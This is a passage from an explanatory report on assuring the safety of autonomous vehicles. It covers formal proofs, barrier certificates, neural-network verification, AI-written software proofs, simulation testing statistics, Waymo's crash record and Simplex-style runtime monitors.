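Each step preserves the invariant, so, as in the earlier proof, a car that starts with enough room has stopped by the time the gap reaches zero.

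The argument works for every speed, braking rate and cycle length, and it shows an engineer what to change when the design changes. Suppose the software may also speed up by a metres per second every second. After one such cycle the car has covered vT + aT²/2 and travels at v + aT, so the rule for accelerating becomes

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/2b.

At 20 m/s, with a = 2 and the other numbers as before, the threshold is about 42.8 m. If a programmer added acceleration but kept the old threshold of 42 m, the proof would fail, and the failed step would show the 0.8 m shortfall. Some theorem provers, such as KeYmaera X, are designed for this mixture of software decisions and continuous motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies that prover to a car controlled by a neural network.

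### Barrier certificates and how machines find them

Stopping distance has a neat formula because the car moves in a straight line and brakes at a constant rate. For a drone in wind or a robot arm with several joints, nobody can usually write down where the machine will be after t seconds. A barrier certificate avoids the need to. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the machine and meets three conditions:

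1. B ≥ 0 in every state where the machine may start.
2. B < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B = 0, the machine's motion makes B increase.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the machine would have to take B from zero or above to below zero. The third condition prevents this by requiring B to increase wherever it equals zero, so nobody has to compute any trajectories. For the braking car, B = d − v²/2b. It stays constant during braking instead of increasing, which also suffices here because a constant can't change sign.

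A related object, the Lyapunov function, proves stability. It is zero at the state where the machine should settle, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the machine moves. The energy-like matrix that S2C found for its feedback controllers defines a Lyapunov function.

Checking a proposed B involves only three inequalities, but finding a B that satisfies them is much harder. An older method fixes a form for B, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and requires each condition to reduce to a sum of squares, which can never be negative. It then uses a numerical optimiser to search for coefficients that work, though rounding errors can make a bad candidate look valid. Another method trains a neural network to serve as B. These "neural certificates" are of interest to Ammann's programme because training may succeed where writing a formula by hand is hopeless.

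In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a formula for B and, where the machine needs one, a controller. The system first tests the formula on sampled states and returns any violation to the model. If it finds none, it turns each condition into a separate proof task. Solvers like Z3 look for a counterexample, and the condition holds if a solver proves that none exists. If the solver runs out of time or gives an ambiguous answer, a second agent tries to prove the condition in Lean, and it may not alter the statement to make the proof easier.

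One of their examples has a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The machine starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Its two control inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The model's first proposal was

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it, with control inputs −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Three of the tasks are simple. The control inputs never exceed 0.5 in size. Every starting state lies inside the circle. The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, so the whole unsafe disc lies outside.

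The remaining task was to show that B increases everywhere on the circle. The equations of motion contain a cosine, which two of the four solvers can't handle. A third needs limits on the variables, which this problem lacks, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. Two attempts in Lean then failed on technical slips, but a third proved that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

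Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems. They took 80 distinct systems from 233 entries in earlier papers and a public benchmark, then added harder cases because the older collections contain mostly small problems that solvers can manage. Only 7 of the 80 have five or more state variables, compared with 25 in the full set. LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 (77%), compared with 60% when the language model had one attempt and no feedback. Solvers alone had left something unproved in 22 of the 81.

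These are strong results for a problem that used to need a specialist, but they have three limitations. When a solver settles a condition, the proof depends on that solver being correct, and it is a far larger program than Lean's kernel. Verifiers do sometimes have bugs. The system also accepts any valid certificate without trying to enlarge the region it covers, so a certificate could be correct and still cover too few starting states to be useful. Finally, the equations of motion were given, whereas an engineer with a real drone has to measure them first.

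### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces any other with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The whole network is therefore a very long formula. It has no line of code for a rule such as "brake below 42 m", but a tool can still prove statements about the formula.

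Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1, outputs the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and must never output more than 1.5. A tool can use the bounds on the input to calculate bounds on each layer in turn. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is above the 1.5 limit, either because the output can exceed the limit or because the estimate is loose.

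The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the requirement, so the tool has proved it. The first estimate was loose because it allowed for both neurons being active at once, which never happens.

Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10^90. Good tools are therefore designed to split as little as possible. They can keep each estimate as a formula in x instead of a fixed range. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs at most (1 + x)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these formulas, the x's cancel, which shows without any splitting that the sum is at most 1.

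The first well-known application was in aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its experimental neural version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, to advise the aircraft whether to turn. Each network takes five inputs describing the speeds and relative positions of the two aircraft, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It allowed a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function temporarily while it searched for a solution, and it split the problem into cases only when repeated repairs failed. They used it to prove, for most of the networks, properties such as that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.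 The networks were about ten times larger than those that earlier methods could verify.

Today's verification tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won. It combines formula-like bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, now alongside VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million learned weights. The competition grew from eight teams in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to eleven in 2026.

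The jump from 300 neurons to 138 million weights makes the progress look greater than it is, because the properties differ. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of airspace. A typical property for an image classifier is local robustness, which means that the label of one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A proof of this does not cover any other picture. For a driverless car, engineers would want to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but nobody can yet state that property formally. Farrell and colleagues list scale and the limited range of expressible properties as open challenges.

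The competition also had trouble with rounding. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds them. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers removed this tolerance and ran each counterexample through one fixed version of the software. A tool now earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Results in borderline cases can still depend on how the computer rounds.

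A proof about one decision is not enough to show that a controller is safe, because each decision changes the network's next input. An invariant can extend the proof to a whole sequence of decisions. If the braking car had a neural controller, the proof above would reduce the safety of a whole journey to one property of the network, that it brakes whenever d − vT is less than v²/2b. This condition has a curved boundary, which the competition's specification language could not express until version 2.0 was released in 2026.

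When nobody has found an invariant, a tool can instead compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the machine might reach. ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural controllers connected to models of machines. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool for those benchmarks and finds that the network is often easier to analyze than the machine's motion. In one benchmark, a controller with 500 neurons steers a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot. In the tool's first pass, only 7 of the neurons could be either active or inactive, so there was little to gain from splitting neurons, which means analyzing the two cases separately. Most of the excess in the computed set came from the machine's motion. Across all the benchmarks, the tool always gained more by tightening its description of the motion than by splitting a neuron.

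Those benchmarks needed only an ordinary workstation, but the paper's separate experiments with images took 120 hours on a data-centre processor. This suggests that proofs are feasible for small controllers with a handful of measured inputs. Cameras require more computing, even before anyone considers what the image shows.

### Proofs of real programs

The largest body of machine-written proofs so far concerns ordinary software libraries, not vehicles. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the proofs as covering the compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes.

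The project took its specifications from tests that programmers had already written. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random data into software and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program with an entry point that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. A billion runs without a crash show only that the inputs tried don't cause one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project instead proved for each of the 239 entry points that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

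Random testing cannot feasibly check every input that a proof covers. An eight-byte input has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs total 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, which is the kind of flaw that attackers look for. Failed proofs tend to expose such errors because the prover gets stuck on the input that breaks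 the program.

Some of the theorems therefore describe a repaired library rather than the one people were running. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove correct, so the 239 are only the successful attempts. Every theorem is about a model of a computer, which assumes a RISC-V processor (an open design, less common than those in most laptops and phones), a mathematical description of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. OpenNET lists faults that remain possible, including errors in how simultaneous tasks interact and hardware malfunctions.

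Another part of the project used proof for verification and random tests to help with validation. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

Two other groups soon published proofs about compiled code for more common processors. The security firm Zellic, with its partner V12, covered the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. Ammann points out that a regulator needs good reason to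 believe a proof concerns the system in question. A proof about the compiled program helps with this because that program is what a manufacturer installs.

In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described a team of AI agents, built at Google DeepMind, that proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol on AArch64, a processor design that most phones use. These properties go beyond the absence of crashes. One of them, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on the proof, people must trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. Reading 26,000 lines is a large job, but the proof is about 250 times longer.

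Autonomous vehicles contain a lot of ordinary software, so these methods could remove many faults from their message handling, file formats and encryption, including the kind that the HACMS Red Team exploited. For the driving itself, however, a theorem that the software won't crash doesn't show that the car brakes in time, and neither does the memory safety that Ivory guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the software takes to run, while the braking proof depends on a decision every 0.1 seconds from an onboard computer that is usually doing several things at once.

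Closing that gap would require a specification that, like Signal's, states what the program is for. For the braking car, the specification is a single inequality, and a machine could prove today that the compiled code satisfies it. For a car in traffic, the trusted lines would have to describe tyres, weather, cameras and the behaviour of other people, and no kernel can check whether those lines are true.

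## The case for automated testing in simulation

Synthesis and proof cannot cover a driverless car's cameras because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Testers can work without that definition by putting a simulated pedestrian on a simulated street, running the car's complete software, including its neural networks, and checking whether the car hits the pedestrian. The simulator tracks the pedestrian's exact position, so a program can mark each run as a pass or a fail, and a data centre can repeat the test millions of times without hurting anyone.

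Testing the complete system also catches failures that arise between its parts, such as when a detector scores well but misses something the planner needed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, are wary of testing only the neural network, because its accuracy and the number of its neurons that the tests activate provide little evidence about whether the vehicle is safe.

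### How many clean runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system with this failure probability would pass all n runs only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which is the earlier 3/n rule rearranged.

To show that the braking car fails less than once in a million approaches (p = 10⁻⁶), a tester needs three million clean runs. An approach from 100 m takes seven seconds, three at constant speed and four braking. The runs would take 243 days without a pause on a real track, but less than six hours in a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim.

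Even one crash per million such approaches is not a strict standard, because a fleet that makes 100,000 of them a day could still crash every ten days.

The 95% figure also becomes misleading when a machine produces many candidates and keeps whichever one passes. If 20 programs each have a failure rate of exactly one per million runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes three million runs without failing. A loop that rewrites code until the tests pass, like the one Tripathi and colleagues built for their wheeled robot, should therefore end with tests that it did not use during the rewriting.

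Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to American roads, where crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

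Even a good driverless car will be involved in some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate rather than just put an upper bound on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would be involved in fewer deaths. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive only about four million miles without an injury to show that they match it.

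Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, notes that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He still considers the conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019, *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*) put the requirement at billions of varied miles for each build of the hardware and software, and conclude that a method based mainly on road testing is infeasible.

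Aircraft engineers met this problem decades earlier, because their customary limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Testing to that standard takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that redundancy doesn't solve this. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours would fail together only once per 10 billion hours. Measuring how often they actually fail together takes as many hours as before.

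In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for the next s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program still has about a 1% chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A much stronger conclusion requires either far more hours or good reasons from outside the tests to trust the program.

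Simulation supplies the hours of driving that testing requires. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, already more than Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion. But a simulated mile counts towards that total only if dangerous situations occur as often in the simulator as on the road, and play out in the same way.

### Searching for failures

Most simulated miles, like most real ones, are uneventful. Falsification saves time by searching for failures, which requires measuring how close each run came to one. The usual measure is a robustness score, which is positive if the run met its specification and negative if it didn't. For example, if the gap to an obstacle must never fall below zero, the score is the smallest gap during the run. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, showed how to score more complicated requirements by treating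 "always" as a minimum over time and "eventually" as a maximum.

The braking car, with the correct threshold of 42 m, starts from 101 m. It covers 2 m per decision, so it begins to brake at 41 m. The tester now lets the search vary the braking rate.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Robustness (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 33.3 | +7.7 | Pass |
| 5.5 | 36.4 | +4.6 | Pass |
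| 5.0 | 40.0 | +1.0 | Pass |
| 4.8 | 41.7 | −0.7 | Fail |

A negative score is how far the car would overshoot if it could drive through the obstacle. The car passes the first three tests, but the scores fall steadily, so the search program tries weaker brakes next and soon finds a crash.

Scores don't always guide the search this clearly. If a programmer has typed 40 instead of 42, moving the start from 100 m to 100.1 m makes the score jump from 0 to −1.9 m. Search programs therefore combine small steps with random leaps. When a requirement limits both distance and speed, engineers must also choose sensible scales, because otherwise the program compares metres with metres per second.

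A failure found this way is solid evidence about the simulated system, because anyone can replay it. A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur. A search can also waste engineers' time by producing absurd failures, such as a car that crashes because its brakes have no effect.

To avoid absurd failures, adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and applied it to simulated encounters between aircraft. At each step, a learning program picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error, and adds the logarithm of its probability to a running score. It subtracts a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities,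 so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one the program has found.

Suppose one crash requires the camera to miss a pedestrian in ten successive frames, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The crash has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so its score, the exponent, is −20. Another crash requires a wet road (1 in 10) and a worn brake (1 in 1,000), so it scores −4. The program reports the second crash because its score is higher. But this ranking treats the ten misses as independent. If low sun blinds the camera, it may miss the pedestrian in all ten frames, and the first crash could be more likely than the second. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements, so the results also depended on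 the probabilities the researchers had assigned to each.

### Making rare events common and correcting for it

A regulator will usually want a failure rate as well as a list of failures. Importance sampling can provide one with far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If situation x has probability f(x) on the road and g(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

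p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that failed.

Suppose one approach in a thousand is on ice, the car crashes in one of every thousand icy approaches, and it never crashes on a dry road. The true failure rate is one in a million, so a tester who copies the real mix of roads needs about ten million runs to see ten crashes. If half of all test runs are icy instead, ten crashes take about 20,000 runs, which is 500 times fewer. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 10 × 0.002/20,000, which is again one in a million.

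The method fails when the tester is wrong about which conditions cause crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 dry approaches, perhaps because of a software glitch. The true failure rate is then about 11 in a million. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 dry test runs will end in a crash. In that case, the tester still reports one in a million and has no sign that anything is wrong.

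Choosing g is easy for one car on an icy road, but in traffic the tester would have to change the odds of many manoeuvres by many vehicles over many seconds. Each change adds another factor of f/g, and the product of hundreds of these factors can vary so much from run to run that the estimate becomes useless.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make the choice. The network controls the surrounding cars, which drive normally nearly all the time. At a few critical moments, it raises the odds of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because it changes so few odds, the weights that correct for those changes stay manageable. Such a network is difficult to train because most moments in traffic involve no danger and don't help it learn. The team removed those moments from the training data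 and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense".

They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and tried it with a real car surrounded by simulated traffic on two test tracks. If the highest figure applied to Kalra and Paddock's problem, 8.8 billion miles would shrink to 88,000. But the accuracy of the answer would depend on f, the assumed probability of each manoeuvre on real roads. Researchers estimate f from recordings of human driving, and the manoeuvres that matter most appear least often in them. In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that this scarcity hampers the training of driverless cars as well as their testing. Companies have since turned to simulators that learn from much larger collections of video, although these don't establish how often a given manoeuvre occurs.

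### Where the test situations come from

All these methods need a description of what can vary. Koopman and colleagues describe a scheme from the German project Pegasus with three levels of detail. A functional scenario is ordinary text, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives ranges, perhaps 10 to 40 m for the pedestrian's distance and 1 to 3 m/s for her speed. A concrete scenario fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

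Scenic, a programming language for such descriptions, works mainly at the middle level. *Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a badly parked car, half a metre from the kerb and turned 10 to 20 degrees from the direction of the road. The engineer describes this in a few lines, and the software samples as many concrete scenes as needed. It discards any that break a stated condition, such as that no two cars overlap. Because the engineer specifies probabilities as well as ranges, the same program can be used for random testing or as the starting point for a search.

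Writing these programs by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models to write them. TARGET, which Deng, Yao and colleagues first released in 2023, starts from traffic law. A language model translates each rule into a simple scenario language, a conventional program checks the translation for errors of form and meaning, and another program turns it into a simulation. A later version generated 284 scenarios from 54 traffic rules. In these scenarios, seven driving systems broke rules, collided or had other problems a total of 610 times.

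SAFE, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), generates test scenarios from crash reports, including the sketches that police draw. In the first published version, 50 reports yielded 290 scenarios, 127 of which ended in a collision. Reviewers rated 77.5% of the reconstructions as mostly or totally consistent with the report.

These results show that language models can produce useful tests quickly. They don't show how dangerous the tested systems are, because neither the crashes nor the rules represent ordinary driving. The 610 problems TARGET found may not all be serious faults in the driving software. Developers confirmed two of the underlying issues, one of which was a known limit on what their system could do. A mistranslated rule can also make correct driving look like a violation. This is less harmful than a mistake in a proof's specification, since an engineer who investigates the failure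 will probably notice it. A rule translated too leniently is worse, because real violations can then pass the test, and engineers don't investigate tests that pass.

### How Waymo uses simulation

Older simulators often replayed recorded drives, in which the other traffic doesn't respond to the car being tested. This makes replay a poor test of a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the van behind may drive through it. Waymo considers replay insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other traffic reacts.

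Waymo (2026) introduced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so the car's full perception software can run on its output. Engineers can type a request for snow or a tornado, move other road users around, or ask what would have happened if the car had not yielded. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. Long scenes are harder because quality tends to degrade over time, and Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for them.

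Generative models greatly extend the range of situations that testers can try. Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and an encounter with an elephant, which a fleet would record too rarely to study. But testers can't learn how often a situation occurs on real roads by generating it. Generated scenes are therefore most useful for finding failures, and testers can use them to estimate a failure rate only if they can estimate the probability of each scene from other data.

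The scenes also have to be realistic. Waabi, another company developing self-driving vehicles, reports a 99.7% "realism score" for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score reflects how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Waymo bases its claim to the highest realism to date on internal benchmarks. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, argues that companies should have to prove realism before regulators accept simulated driving tests. The argument is sound, although she has a commercial interest in making it. Even a simulator with a high average score could be unrealistic in rare situations. Showing whether simulated failures recur on a real track requires separate evidence.

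### The record on the road

Waymo also publishes the largest body of crash data for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the rate for human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, Waymo's true rate is probably below a sixth of the human rate.

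Companies must report far smaller bumps than drivers report to the police, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, regardless of fault. Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate because about 32% of them go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The comparison doesn't fully account for the time of day, because nobody has suitable data on when people drive.

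The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how researchers filtered the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a person in control.

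| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | — | 68% fewer than human drivers |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | — |

The two studies used different methods and agree closely on injuries, so it is hard to dismiss Waymo's figures as biased in the company's favour. The broader measure from IIHS varies more by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, so the safety gain doesn't seem to come from erratic braking that shifts crashes onto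 the drivers behind. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

There are still too few miles to compare deaths meaningfully. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatal outcomes in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't attempt the comparison and instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

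The road record is good evidence for Waymo's whole process, of which simulation is a large part. It can't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo also tests on closed courses and public roads, and its cars can get remote advice from a person. The figures also combine results from many software releases.

### What a clean test campaign misses

If a tester varies only the braking car's starting distance, the car can pass three million runs and still hit the obstacle in the rain. Varying the braking rate too would expose the problem within a few runs, as it did in the search above, but the tester has to think of doing so.

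No list of parameters can be complete for a real city. Koopman and colleagues observe that no digital record describes every combination of road, weather, behaviour and sensor fault that a car could meet, and that the world keeps changing. They think the main purpose of driving on real roads is to discover requirements that nobody has written down. Waymo accepts much of this argument, and its engineers have found that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

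Road data can at least help estimate how often vehicles will meet something new. Under a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type roughly equals the share of past encounters whose type has appeared exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and 200 of them are of types seen only once, about 2% of its next unusual encounters will be of types it hasn't recorded. Running more simulations can't provide this number, because a simulator produces only what its designers or training data put into it.

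A situation can also cause trouble even when it is on the list. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

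Two more recalls followed that month, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo had already considered hand signals. In August it had used an officer directing traffic at a crash as an example of what its vision-language models help the car interpret. But officers gesture in many ways, and road crews arrange cones and signs differently at every site, so a test suite can include "construction zone" and "police officer" and still omit the variation that the car mishandles.

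The road-safety figures would not have given a warning either. The incidents on Highway 101 involved no collision, so they don't count as crashes, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

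## The case for guarding an unverified system while it runs

Tests always miss some situations, and each new release needs new tests. Supporters of runtime assurance therefore leave the driving software unverified and put a small monitor between it and the vehicle's controls. If a command would make the vehicle unsafe, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup once. Developers can then retrain or rewrite everything else as often as they like, because every command must pass the monitor before it reaches the brakes or steering.

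Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor doesn't have to deal with comfort, speed or reaching the destination. Verifying it therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated when that controller changes. This makes the approach attractive for large neural networks, which current tools can rarely prove safe.

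Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the backup fails in one of every 10,000 takeovers, perhaps because of a worn brake. If the backup has to take over once per 1,000 hours, the vehicle crashes about once per 10 million hours. If an update to the main controller makes takeovers hourly, the vehicle crashes about once per 10,000 hours, even though the backup hasn't changed. Developers can therefore change the main controller freely only if the backup doesn't have to take over much more often than before.

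The US Air Force already uses such a guard, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

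### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, Simplex, has an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a safe controller, a monitor and a rule for switching between the two controllers. In every cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict where that command would leave it at the end of the cycle.
3. If the safe controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the command goes through.
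4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the safe controller takes over.

A recoverable state is one from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle safe. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state stays in such states, because the safe controller takes over whenever the proposed command would lead out of them. Engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance, as in the braking game, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre on board in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does.

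For the braking car, the safe controller simply brakes at the full rate b. Suppose a neural network drives the car and proposes an acceleration a for the next cycle of length T. The condition for accelerating in the general braking proof now becomes the monitor's switching rule. The command goes through only if

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/2b.

The safe controller takes over when one more cycle would leave the car less than its stopping distance. Checking only the end of the cycle is enough, because the spare room, d − v²/2b, never grows while the car moves forward and so is smallest at that point.

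The table applies the rule at 20 m/s with a gap of 42.5 m, a braking rate of 5 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s.

| Proposed command | Gap after the cycle | Stopping distance after the cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently (2 m/s²) | 40.51 m | 39.20 m | Goes through |
| Keep speed | 40.50 m | 40.00 m | Goes through |
| Speed up (2 m/s²) | 40.49 m | 40.80 m | Safe controller brakes |

Even a network that never brakes can't cause a crash in this model. Starting from 101 m away, the distance at which the mistyped controller failed to prevent a crash, the car keeps its speed until the gap is 41 m. The monitor then switches to the safe controller, which stops the car with a metre to spare.

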